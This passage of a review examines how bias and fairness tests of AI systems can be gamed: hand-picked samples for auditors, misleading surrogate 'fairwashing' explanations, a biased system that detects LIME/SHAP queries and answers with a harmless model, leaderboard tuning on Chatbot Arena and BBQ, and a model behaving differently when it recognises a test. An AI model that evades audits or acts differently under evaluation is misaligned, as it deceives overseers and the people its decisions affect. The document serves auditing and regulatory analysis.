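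A better rule would require the vendor to show that the whole interval lies within an acceptable gap, such as five points. Small samples and long lists of attributes would then count against the vendor, because both widen the interval. Meding and Hagendorff recommend always reporting such intervals, but in 2023 they knew of no standard bias detection toolkit that calculated them by default.

Developers can also choose how to divide their data. They usually train a model on one part and test it on the rest, and the division can change which model looks fairest. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, divided Boston mortgage data at random ten times and trained four types of model on each division, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points, against 9.0 to 10.6 for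 the others. But on its best division its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. On German credit data, its average gap was 9.2 points and its smallest was 0.8.

A developer could make this mistake honestly by dividing the data only once, or by testing in one place and selling in another. When Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgages in Boston's county and then applied them to a more rural area nearby, the gap grew from 1.0 to 5.9 points for the best model and from 8.7 to 30.6 for logistic regression, and a different model became the fairest.

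Some searching is desirable because it can find a fairer model that works just as well. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of how lenders test for discrimination, reports that a few firms build thousands of candidate models and select the fairest whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. The selected model may well be fairer than the one the firm would otherwise have used, but its measured gap will partly reflect luck, as Goodhart's law predicts whenever the highest score is chosen. The firm can correct for this by measuring the selected model once more on data not used in the search.

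Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their analysis in advance and record every analysis they run. They point out that US courts already expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is more than chance, and argue that companies claiming to be fair should meet a comparable standard. An auditor should apply the registered analysis to later applicants, such as next quarter's, because the vendor may already have looked at its existing data.

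### Unrepresentative samples

Even a registered analysis can mislead if the company chooses which records are analysed. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) tested whether an outsider could detect that a company had published a hand-picked subset of its decisions. In the simulation, a lender's approval rates for two groups differed by 20 percentage points. The lender published 200 of its 1,000 decisions, chosen to bring the gap below ten points while keeping the applicants' incomes close to those of the whole population.

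The outsider had an independent random sample of 200 applicants and knew that income was the only financial detail that mattered, but did not know the lender's decisions on those applicants. In the conditions most favourable to the lender, a statistical comparison of incomes flagged the lender's sample about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest sample. A cruder selection that ignored incomes was easier to detect. The researchers also hid gaps in COMPAS scores and in predictions from census data, using samples that resembled the full population about as closely as random ones did.

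Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, gave the checker a much stronger position. Their auditor receives a sample from the company, but a supervisory authority can obtain the full dataset, including the decisions, and test whether the sample matches it. They trained models on seven datasets, all with impact ratios below 0.8. For each, they searched for the sample with the highest ratio that would still pass seven statistical tests. They drew 100 samples at each stage of the search, which gave the simulated company repeated tries.

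| What the model predicts | True impact ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud (simulated data) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income (recent US data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Income (1994 US census) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
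| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

In three cases the company could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected, even with the larger sample. Two of these models were already fairly close to that threshold. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases were positive, so a 10% sample contained about 20 of them, and changing a few was enough. A regulator should therefore demand especially large samples for decisions where one outcome is rare, such as hiring for a very selective job. In the other four cases the tests kept the ratio well below 0.8, so a large disparity was difficult to hide when positive decisions were common and the authority had the full data.

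On three datasets, tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each combination of values occurs, rejected every sample in which people's details, groups or decisions had been altered. Tests based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the records had moved overall, were less reliable against methods designed to keep that distance small. Manipulated samples built from genuine records were the hardest to detect. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend combining several tests, requiring larger samples and not letting the company choose the records.

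An authority that holds the full dataset can also calculate the impact ratio directly, so the statistical tests are more useful for showing that the company misled its auditor than for finding the bias. If an auditor can process only a sample, the company should hand over a complete, numbered list of applications before it learns which ones the auditor wants. This prevents the company from hand-picking applications from the list, although it could still leave some off.

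A second source of data can expose missing or altered records. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) considers a regulator that can query a platform through its official data connection and collect data independently. The regulator can easily detect manipulation if it has a good idea of how closely the two sources should agree, but otherwise it cannot defend itself against manipulation. For a hiring tool, the second source could be applicants' own copies of their applications and rejection letters, though people who keep and share these may not be typical.

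### Explanations that look fairer than the decisions

A company may give an auditor an explanation of its model instead of records of its decisions. If the model is too complicated for a person to follow, as many are, the company can train a simple one to imitate it, such as a short list of if–then rules, and present this as an explanation of how the original works. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) used the word "fairwashing" to mean giving the false impression that a model respects an ethical value, and tested how well a misleading imitation could create that impression.

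In one experiment, a model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people imagined to be demanding an explanation, the rates at which men and women received the favourable prediction differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers searched for rule lists that agreed with the model as often as possible while showing a smaller gap. The best list agreed on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. FairML, an auditing tool that ranks the influence of each input, placed sex second for the original model and last for the rule list. On data about reoffending, the best rule list cut the gap between races from 17 to 8 points but agreed with the model on only 74.8% of cases, a low enough rate that an auditor should be more suspicious.

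An imitation can agree closely with the real model and still hide much of the gap because, as with false answers during an audit, it only needs to change a few decisions. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, an imitation can cut the gap from 13 points to 5.8 by disagreeing with the real model on only 72 of 2,000 cases, or 3.6%. An imitation that is wrong 9% of the time could therefore easily hide most of the gap.

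Explaining a single decision is easier still, because the rule list has to agree with the model about only one person. The researchers examined 2,634 women who received the unfavourable prediction and whose treatment relative to similar people showed a gap above five points. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her the same result and showed no gap. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, that misleading imitations could also explain decisions about people outside the original group, and could transfer to other models. Checking an explanation against new cases may therefore fail to show that it is misleading.

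An explanation can also mislead even when it is true. A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have changed the decision, and there are often many correct answers. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells a rejected woman it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the second explanation.

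But the lender could announce a different preference after seeing all the possible explanations. Hinns and colleagues show that ranking the same five explanations by overall distance, also a standard method, can give first place to one that does not mention gender. In their experiments, ordinary differences in method often changed the quality of explanations more than cherry-picking did, so auditors could not reliably distinguish cherry-picking from ordinary variation, even with full access to the procedure. They recommend setting a standard procedure beforehand. That is more promising than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards, but it works only if the agreed procedure selects explanations that mention gender when gender affects the decision.

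Auditors have had more success with imitations of whole models. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, compare the imitation's errors in each group. An honest imitation tends to make similar errors for men and women, but a misleading one makes different errors because it must favour the group that the real model disfavours, or disfavour the other. The auditor needs only the users' data, the company's decisions and the imitation, not access to the company's model.

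Shamsabadi and colleagues also proved that even an honest imitation normally understates the gap. Let T be the share of the real model's approvals that the imitation also approves, and F the share of its refusals that the imitation wrongly approves. If both are the same in each group,

gap in the imitation = gap in the real model × (T − F)

This holds because the imitation approves a share T of the people the real model approves and a share F of the rest. With a real gap of 20 points, T at 90% and F at 10%, the imitation shows a gap of 16 points. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, so the auditor has to look at the pattern of errors. In experiments on three datasets, this check separated honest from misleading imitations. In a simulation of a company that knew about the check and tried to evade it, the imitation still showed a gap of more than ten points, which defeated much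 of the imitation's purpose.

An auditor who has the decisions can also measure the gap in them directly, so has little reason to accept the gap in an imitation instead. The people who complain may be unrepresentative, so the auditor should also ask for other applicants' decisions. Explanations can still help show why a gap exists, but they are weak evidence that there isn't one.

The same caution applies to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each input influenced a decision by querying the model with altered inputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes an attack in which a biased system recognises these queries and answers them with a harmless model, so both methods make the system look fair. The review concludes that explanations produced after a decision can still be useful in practice, but that the attack limits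 what they can guarantee. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and found that a new quality score, AXE, always rated correct explanations above manipulated ones. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one known attack.

### Tuning to a public benchmark

The best evidence about selective reporting for language models comes from a real leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released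 Llama 4.

To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, enough that the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high by luck. The researchers also submitted two different versions, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

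Some of that second difference may be genuine, since a company that tests several versions can find one that people prefer. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest the gains can be large, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is more informative because any difference between them must come from chance.

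Companies can also train on questions like those people ask on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed number of examples and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third.

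The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their proposed reforms would still help any benchmark. They want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so findings about it are not direct evidence about bias benchmarks. But developers have at least as much opportunity to tune a model to BBQ, whose questions are public and come from only 325 templates. A model could learn to answer "unknown" to questions of that form and still follow stereotypes when it writes a story or ranks job applications. A tester can check for this by writing new questions of similar difficulty about the same stereotypes. If the model does much worse on them, the published score probably reflects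 familiarity with the test.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if its developer did not intend this and ran the test honestly. A good score is then a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

### Open and hidden tests

Outsiders need a test's code to recalculate a result and its questions to find faults, such as the meaningless stereotypes in early benchmarks. But if these are published, a developer can also use them to adjust its product until it passes. Lafargue and colleagues assumed that the company knew which statistical tests the authority would use, and considered this assumption legally reasonable. A company that did not know would have had more trouble finding samples that passed all seven tests.

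If the whole test were secret, a company that failed could not challenge a mistake in it, and the public would have to trust whoever ran it. A regulator could also change the cut-off for a favoured company without anyone noticing.

Regulators can publish the code, the measure and the cut-off while keeping the test cases secret until after the test, because knowing the formula for an impact ratio does not help a vendor much if it cannot predict which applicants the auditor will use. Black and colleagues favour a version of this for lending, in which a regulator runs each company's model on a hypothetical population that the company has not seen. The population must still resemble real borrowers, or the test could pass a model that treats them badly.

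Hidden test sets become less reliable as developers use them repeatedly. Black and colleagues cite research in which developers' models became overfitted to a hidden test set, so their scores on it no longer reflected their performance on new data. A developer that submits many versions and sees each score learns which changes raise the score, without reading the questions. Chatbot Arena has the same weakness even though visitors write new questions every day, because companies can submit many versions and train on similar material.

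A hidden test therefore needs a limit on submissions, a public record of every score and a regular supply of new cases. The tester can keep some secret cases from year to year so that results stay comparable, and publish the cases it retires. Outsiders could then check the retired cases for errors and rerun them to verify the old scores, but they would have to trust the tester about the cases still in use.

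## How teams use the tools and what developers publish

In most experiments so far, the people who manipulated bias tests understood them well. Engineers who run such tests at work often have a deadline and little training in fairness, so a misleading result can come from inexperience as easily as from bad faith. Some researchers have studied this by watching and interviewing engineers, and others have tallied which test results developers publish.

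### Engineers trying a toolkit for the first time

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each received records of about 650 Portuguese secondary-school students and built a model to predict who would need extra tutoring. Then, in a one-hour session, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and used it to check and repair their models while thinking aloud.

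Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring sensitive columns, such as sex or address. This is unreliable because other columns can carry much of the same information, which none of the seven considered. A team that deletes the column also can no longer measure the gap.

The software also influenced what the participants tried to predict. Seven first planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, but both toolkits work better with yes-or-no predictions, and five of the seven switched. Switching can change what a test detects. Suppose a model underestimates every girl's grade by one point. Comparing average errors would reveal this, but comparing pass-or-fail predictions would miss it if no girl was within a point of the pass mark.

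Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason about whether the chosen measure and groups suited the problem. Programmers often copy examples, but the measure and groups in an example about loans may be wrong for tutoring. Madaio, Chen and colleagues likewise warn in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose fairness resources can be too far removed from a team's own case to be usable.

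The short session may have encouraged copying, although participants said they would do the same at work. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Of 31 people who answered a question about how their organisation deals with fairness, five said it had a defined process, 15 said it had none and 11 were unsure. These results may understate the problem, because the researchers advertised the survey partly in online communities interested in fairness, and only 21 of the 71 people who started it finished.

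In the same survey, 22 of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Customers and regulators can therefore probably get more testing by asking for it, though a test run on request is weaker evidence of commitment to fairness.

### Reflection or a box to tick

In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) investigated whether toolkits make engineers think harder about harm. They interviewed 30 unpaid volunteers with 2 to 15 years' experience of machine learning, 20 of whom had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. Each volunteer talked through a hospital's request for a model to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The other ten, who were new to fairness testing, then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting whether people would make high or low use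 of medical services.

On the first task, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. After the tutorial, they discussed whether their models might treat groups unequally, compared measures, and weighed fairness against accuracy. One had realised that "it's not only about the dataset, but there's bias everywhere". Those who already knew the toolkits valued them mainly for saving time and helping to explain fairness to colleagues who could not read code.

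The same interviews contain evidence of box-ticking. Six of the ten newcomers took the toolkit at face value, as did four of the nine people with some experience of fairness work and two of the 11 with the most. They calculated every available measure without considering what each meant, or declared a model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen measure reached a certain value. One participant said that fairness at many companies is "just a small checkbox". Another thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was making people realise how difficult fairness is.

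Experience seems to help, but the groups are small. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the newcomers and the most experienced group about 8% of the time. How people had learned about fairness may matter more. All ten participants who had discussed it with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case, while half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every measure without considering what it meant.

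The study cannot show that the toolkit caused the newcomers' improvement, because no newcomers did the second task without the tutorial and the interviewer's questions had already drawn attention to possible harms. One newcomer gave more credit to the discussion than to the toolkit. People who volunteer to spend two hours discussing algorithmic harm are likely to be more interested in it than most engineers, so uncritical use could be more common outside the study.

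Engineers who do reflect may be unable to act on what they find. Participants often told Balayn and colleagues that whoever had requested a model had the final say on its use, and very few described a clear allocation of responsibility for harms. One participant feared a public backlash if a company admitted that it altered a model's outputs to make them fairer. Fear of backlash could therefore lead companies to hide fairness fixes as well as faults.

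If a company uses Fairlearn, somebody there has probably thought about fairness, but an outsider can't tell from this how carefully. It is more useful to ask who chose the groups and the fairness measure, and whether that person could have delayed the launch.

### Which documents developers would share

Some ethics tools are questionnaires for developers instead of software that measures bias. For *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025) found 213 ethics tools in the literature and selected four questionnaires to try with developers of Portuguese language models. After a pilot, they continued with the two that the developers rated best. Model Cards is a form for describing a model, its intended uses, its data and its test results. Harms Modeling is a long list of ways technology can hurt people, which developers rate by severity, scale, probability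 and frequency.

The researchers read out the questions in 35 sessions of about an hour each, then wrote up the answers as finished documents. Eleven developers of four models took part in the main study, and ten completed a final questionnaire. None of the ten had assessed the ethics of their model before the interviews, although four already knew of Model Cards. Everyone who gave an opinion agreed that both tools helped identify risks. Three of the ten said they would use such a tool again, five might and two would not.

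Eight of the ten developers thought that the Harms Modeling document revealed more ethical considerations about their model. But when asked which document they would like to share publicly, the developers chose only the Model Cards one, because it was clearer, more objective and easier to read. These are reasonable grounds, and several developers complained that much of Harms Modeling did not apply to language models, but the public would still see the document that most of them thought revealed fewer ethical considerations.

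The developers also disagreed about what a risk document should contain. Each team discussed the questions together, then its members separately judged whether their model carried each of 24 risks. Within the four teams, members disagreed about 10, 2, 8 and 18 of the risks. The team with two disagreements had two members, who both thought their language model had none of the other 22 risks, including toxic language and social stereotypes. Agreement within a team therefore does not guarantee accuracy, and a published list of risks may depend on who wrote it.

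Silva and colleagues concluded that the tools raise general ethical issues but miss harms specific to Portuguese. However, seven of the ten developers said that one tool or the other addressed the representation of Portuguese-speaking cultures. The pilot team said that developers seldom change a finished model for ethical reasons, so a questionnaire given at the end can record a problem but is unlikely to lead to a fix.

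### Tools for use inside the company

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined the instructions ethics toolkits give their users. They collected 57 toolkits and selected 27 for variety and signs of use. Technology companies had helped write 16 of the 27. Most of the toolkits treat ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists, even when their documentation describes fairness as partly a social problem. Many recommend consulting the people a system affects but give little guidance on how to find them or how much influence they should have. One toolkit for governments recommends "power-aware" engagement with communities but gives officials no method for it.

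Some of the toolkits take their definition of fairness from elsewhere. For example, Audit-AI relies on the US employment guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, without addressing whether they suit other countries or other kinds of decision. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit instead gives community groups questions to put to policymakers and vendors. Wong and colleagues analysed documentation but did not observe anyone using it, so a well-organised company may supply the missing guidance itself. However, few respondents to Deng and colleagues' survey worked for an organisation with even a defined process.

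Most ethics tools also leave the company to judge itself. Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI Ethics to Work*, gathered 169 AI ethics documents, mostly statements of principle, and found 39 that offered a practical tool. Nearly all were for self-assessment, and only five had any external element. The exceptions included public registers of algorithms and standards from IEEE, an engineering association, that require outside verification. All 16 impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire, but only five included a way for affected people to take part. Environmental impact assessments, an older model for these assessments, require public participation.

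A team may look harder for faults if it does not have to publish each one, so internal use is not in itself a sign of ethics washing. It becomes one when a company advertises the assessment as proof of fairness but will not release the result. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* warns that incomplete or ineffective governance tools can create a false sense of confidence, and that too many of these tools lack meaningful oversight.

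Open-source software does not solve this problem. Anyone can inspect the code Fairlearn uses to calculate a gap between groups, but only the company that ran it knows the result. Ayling and Chapman's collection ended in December 2020, so it does not show how far later laws have changed the balance between internal and external checks.

### What leading developers report

Most of what developers publish about the most capable general-purpose models is in system cards and model cards, the reports they issue with a new model. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is part of an annual series that tracks which test results these cards contain. It found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, such as MMLU for general knowledge and SWE-bench for programming. Reporting on responsible AI benchmarks, which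 cover qualities such as safety and fairness, has not kept up.

Most entries in the index's table of responsible AI benchmarks are empty, according to AI News, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that developers disclose tests for bias, harmful outputs and misuse less often than capability tests, and without a consistent structure, which makes systems hard to compare. The index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, warned that "independent testing does not always confirm what developers report".

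The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including their data, computing power, testing and how their models are used. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall partly reflects changes to the index, which added questions and covered some companies for the first time. A high score doesn't show that a model is fair, because developers earn points for disclosing results, whether good or bad.

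A developer with a blank entry may still have run a test. It may have disliked the result, considered the test uninformative, or used one that the index does not count. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 200 developers and half of those who run a bias test get a bad result. Developers publish 90% of the good results but only 40% of the bad ones.

If all 200 developers run the test, 70 publish no score, and 60 of those (86%) are hiding a bad result. If only 100 run it, 135 publish no score, and 30 of those (22%) are hiding one. A missing score is strong evidence of a bad result only when outsiders know that every developer ran the test. Requiring developers to list every test they run, even without the scores, would therefore make missing scores much more informative.

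### Keeping the same test from one release to the next

A developer that replaces its bias tests with each release can avoid showing that a model has become worse. As examples, the table gives one comparison for each of four developers, based on the reports they published with their models. It does not survey the whole industry.

| Developer | Earlier release | Later release | Same public test kept? |
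|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (2023): BBQ | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026): BBQ | Yes |
| OpenAI | o1 (2024): BBQ | GPT-5 (2025): BBQ | Yes |
| Google (open models) | Gemma 2 (2024): BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and others | Gemma 3 (2025): a summary of internal tests | No |
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023): BOLD, which compares the tone of text about different groups | Llama 4 (2025): its own figures on political questions | No |

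Gemma 2's model card has a table of scores on public bias tests. Google reported major improvements for Gemma 3 on harms such as stereotyping but gave no scores that outsiders could compare with Gemma 2's. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4. That may be a real improvement, but refusal rates cannot be compared with results about the tone of text.

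A developer that cares about bias might rightly replace BBQ or CrowS-Pairs with a better test, because both have weaknesses. The simplest way to distinguish this from selective reporting is to publish results from both the old and new tests for at least one release. Readers could then see whether the old score had worsened just before the developer abandoned the test.

Continuing to use a test is also modest evidence of a developer's commitment when a good score is almost certain. A long series of results is more informative if the test is still hard enough that a new model could score worse than earlier ones.

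### Developers' own tests of political bias

Political bias in chatbots differs from unequal treatment of groups of applicants, but it illustrates what happens when developers design their own tests. There is no agreed benchmark, users on both political sides complain, and each developer has to decide what a neutral answer is.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing a political opinion as its own, covering only some legitimate perspectives, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses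 showed any sign of political bias.

That last figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased. The average user might never notice this, but someone who often discussed politics would.

Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* a month later. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as an essay defending a liberal health policy and another defending a conservative one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model put equal effort into both. The test also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. The refusal rate is necessary because a model that refused both requests would also treat the two sides equally.

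Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic published this ranking even though two competitors came slightly ahead of its own models, which makes it less likely that the company designed the test simply to win. But the ranking also put Claude ahead of GPT-5, and Anthropic acknowledged that its choice of settings could have affected the comparison.

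Outsiders can check Anthropic's test more fully than OpenAI's. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone who can query the models can repeat the test, substitute another grader or add new pairs. They may not get identical scores, since developers update and retire models. OpenAI published its definitions, the five faults and some example prompts, which are enough to build a similar test but not to recompute its scores. Nobody outside the company can check its estimate for ChatGPT as a whole, because it depends on private records of users' conversations.

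Even a test that anyone can rerun reflects its designer's idea of neutrality. Anthropic has said that it trains Claude towards even-handedness, so the company defined the goal, trained the model to meet it, wrote the test and supplied the grader. It repeated the grading with GPT-5 and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the scores simply reflect bias in its own model's grading. But two graders that follow the same instructions apply the same definition of neutrality. Someone who thinks the evidence on a topic clearly favours one side could regard equal treatment as a fault, and rerunning the test would not settle that disagreement. Both tests also concentrate on US politics, so a good score is little guide to how a model handles an election in India or Brazil.

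## What written standards and laws fix, and what they leave to the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own definition of political neutrality because there was no agreed one to adopt. Legislators and standards bodies have, however, published a lot on bias against groups of people. Testing for this bias requires choosing the groups, the metric (the measure of fairness), the threshold and the data. The more of these choices a law or standard fixes instead of leaving to the developer, the more an outsider can learn from a pass. It also matters who sees the result and what happens if the system fails.

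### The draft European standard on bias

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 requires their providers, the organisations that develop them or put them on the market, to examine their data for bias and take appropriate steps against it, but does not specify a metric or threshold. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act in effect outsources such questions to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that have a joint committee on AI and mainly technical expertise.

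The committee's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it would require of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, race, religion, disability and age.
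2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the tolerances, meaning how large an error is acceptable, before testing.
4. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.
5. Test the data and the system's output. The draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

The standards bodies' public descriptions are much shorter. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page about the draft from the German standards body DIN, confirms that the draft contains requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in algorithm design. The page does not mention tolerances or a bias profile, so those details rest on Napolitano's account. The committee may also change them before publishing the standard.

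According to DIN's summary, the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.) This wording could exclude bias like that of the US health algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need. The developer specified cost as the target, so a system that predicted cost equally well for every group would have matched its specification. The Act is stricter, because Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination whether or not the provider wanted them. A provider who relied only on the narrow reading of the draft could miss some of these.

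Fixing tolerances in advance helps only if outsiders can confirm when the provider fixed them. The provider keeps the bias profile in its own files, so an authority that reads it two years later may be unable to tell whether the provider wrote it before or after a private trial. The provider could easily remove this doubt by depositing a dated copy with an authority before testing.

According to Napolitano, the draft also requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming it acceptable until someone proves otherwise. Suppose a tool selects about half of all applicants, and a provider tests it on 50 men and 50 women and finds a gap of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends nearly 20 points either side of that gap, so an ordinary significance test would not show bias. If the provider instead had to show that the whole interval lay within a tolerance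 of five points, the tool would fail. To pass, the provider would have to test about 770 people from each group if the measured gap were zero, and about 4,800 if it were three points.

The provider still chooses the metric and the tolerance. The vendor of the hiring tool with equal error rates and an impact ratio of 0.60 could choose equal opportunity as its metric, set a tolerance of five points and pass. It could reasonably justify that metric by explaining that employers want qualified people to have equal chances. A competitor could choose equal selection rates for equally good reasons and also pass, and a buyer could not tell from the two results which tool treats applicants better.

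If outcome tests are optional, disparities in the decisions people make using a system's output can go unmeasured. Suppose a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women but generally ranks the men higher, and the employer hires the top ten candidates, eight men and two women. The impact ratio is 1 for the shortlist but 0.25 for the hires. The provider may not know whom its customers hired, which is a fair reason not to make it solely responsible for testing outcomes, but the employer, as the deployer, does know.

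The public would not see the bias profile, which Napolitano says stays between providers and authorities. Buyers should learn a little more, because Article 13 of the Act requires a system's instructions to include its performance for specific groups where appropriate. Applicants have some rights to an explanation of a decision, but no right to know in advance which definition of fairness the provider chose. Napolitano points out that finding discrimination therefore still depends on someone deciding to look. After the campaign group Global Witness investigated job advertisements on Facebook, equality authorities in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's algorithm delivered them in a discriminatory way. In France, it had shown advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Meta rejected the French ruling,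 arguing that the algorithm is simply meant to reach the people most interested.

### From draft to legal presumption

A European standard is voluntary, but it gains legal weight once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system that complies with a cited standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers, so public authorities bear the burden of disproving it. A provider may comply in some other way, but it must then justify its method.

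If the Commission cites prEN 18283 in its present form, a provider that follows the procedure and meets its own tolerances will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. An authority could still challenge a poorly justified metric, but it would have to argue that the choice did not satisfy the standard, or that the system broke the Act despite meeting the standard. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the national bodies that deal with discrimination, lists ambiguous thresholds and gaps in the data needed to measure bias as open challenges.

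The Commission cited the first standard for the Act, on quality management, on 14 October 2026. A quality management system is the set of policies, roles and records by which a company controls its work. The draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines "quality" as compliance with the Act and lets an organisation conduct its own "audit". A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an audited quality system even if no outsider had computed a selection rate.

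For nearly all the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, a system needs no outside assessment before launch. The provider checks its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. The main exception is biometrics, where some providers must use an outside assessor. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least in the initial phase, because professional certifiers have experience of product safety and the risks here are of a different kind. The worry about unqualified certifiers is reasonable, but the limit leaves the provider to choose the metric, run the test and judge the result.

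A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must document that assessment, give it to the authorities on request and still register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps the registration but simplifies its content. The exemption is not available for Annex III systems that profile individuals, which always count as high-risk. Most software that scores job applicants profiles them.

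If an authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. On paper, these penalties are much heavier than those for breaching any voluntary text.

None of it applies yet to hiring or credit tools. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates:

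- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026
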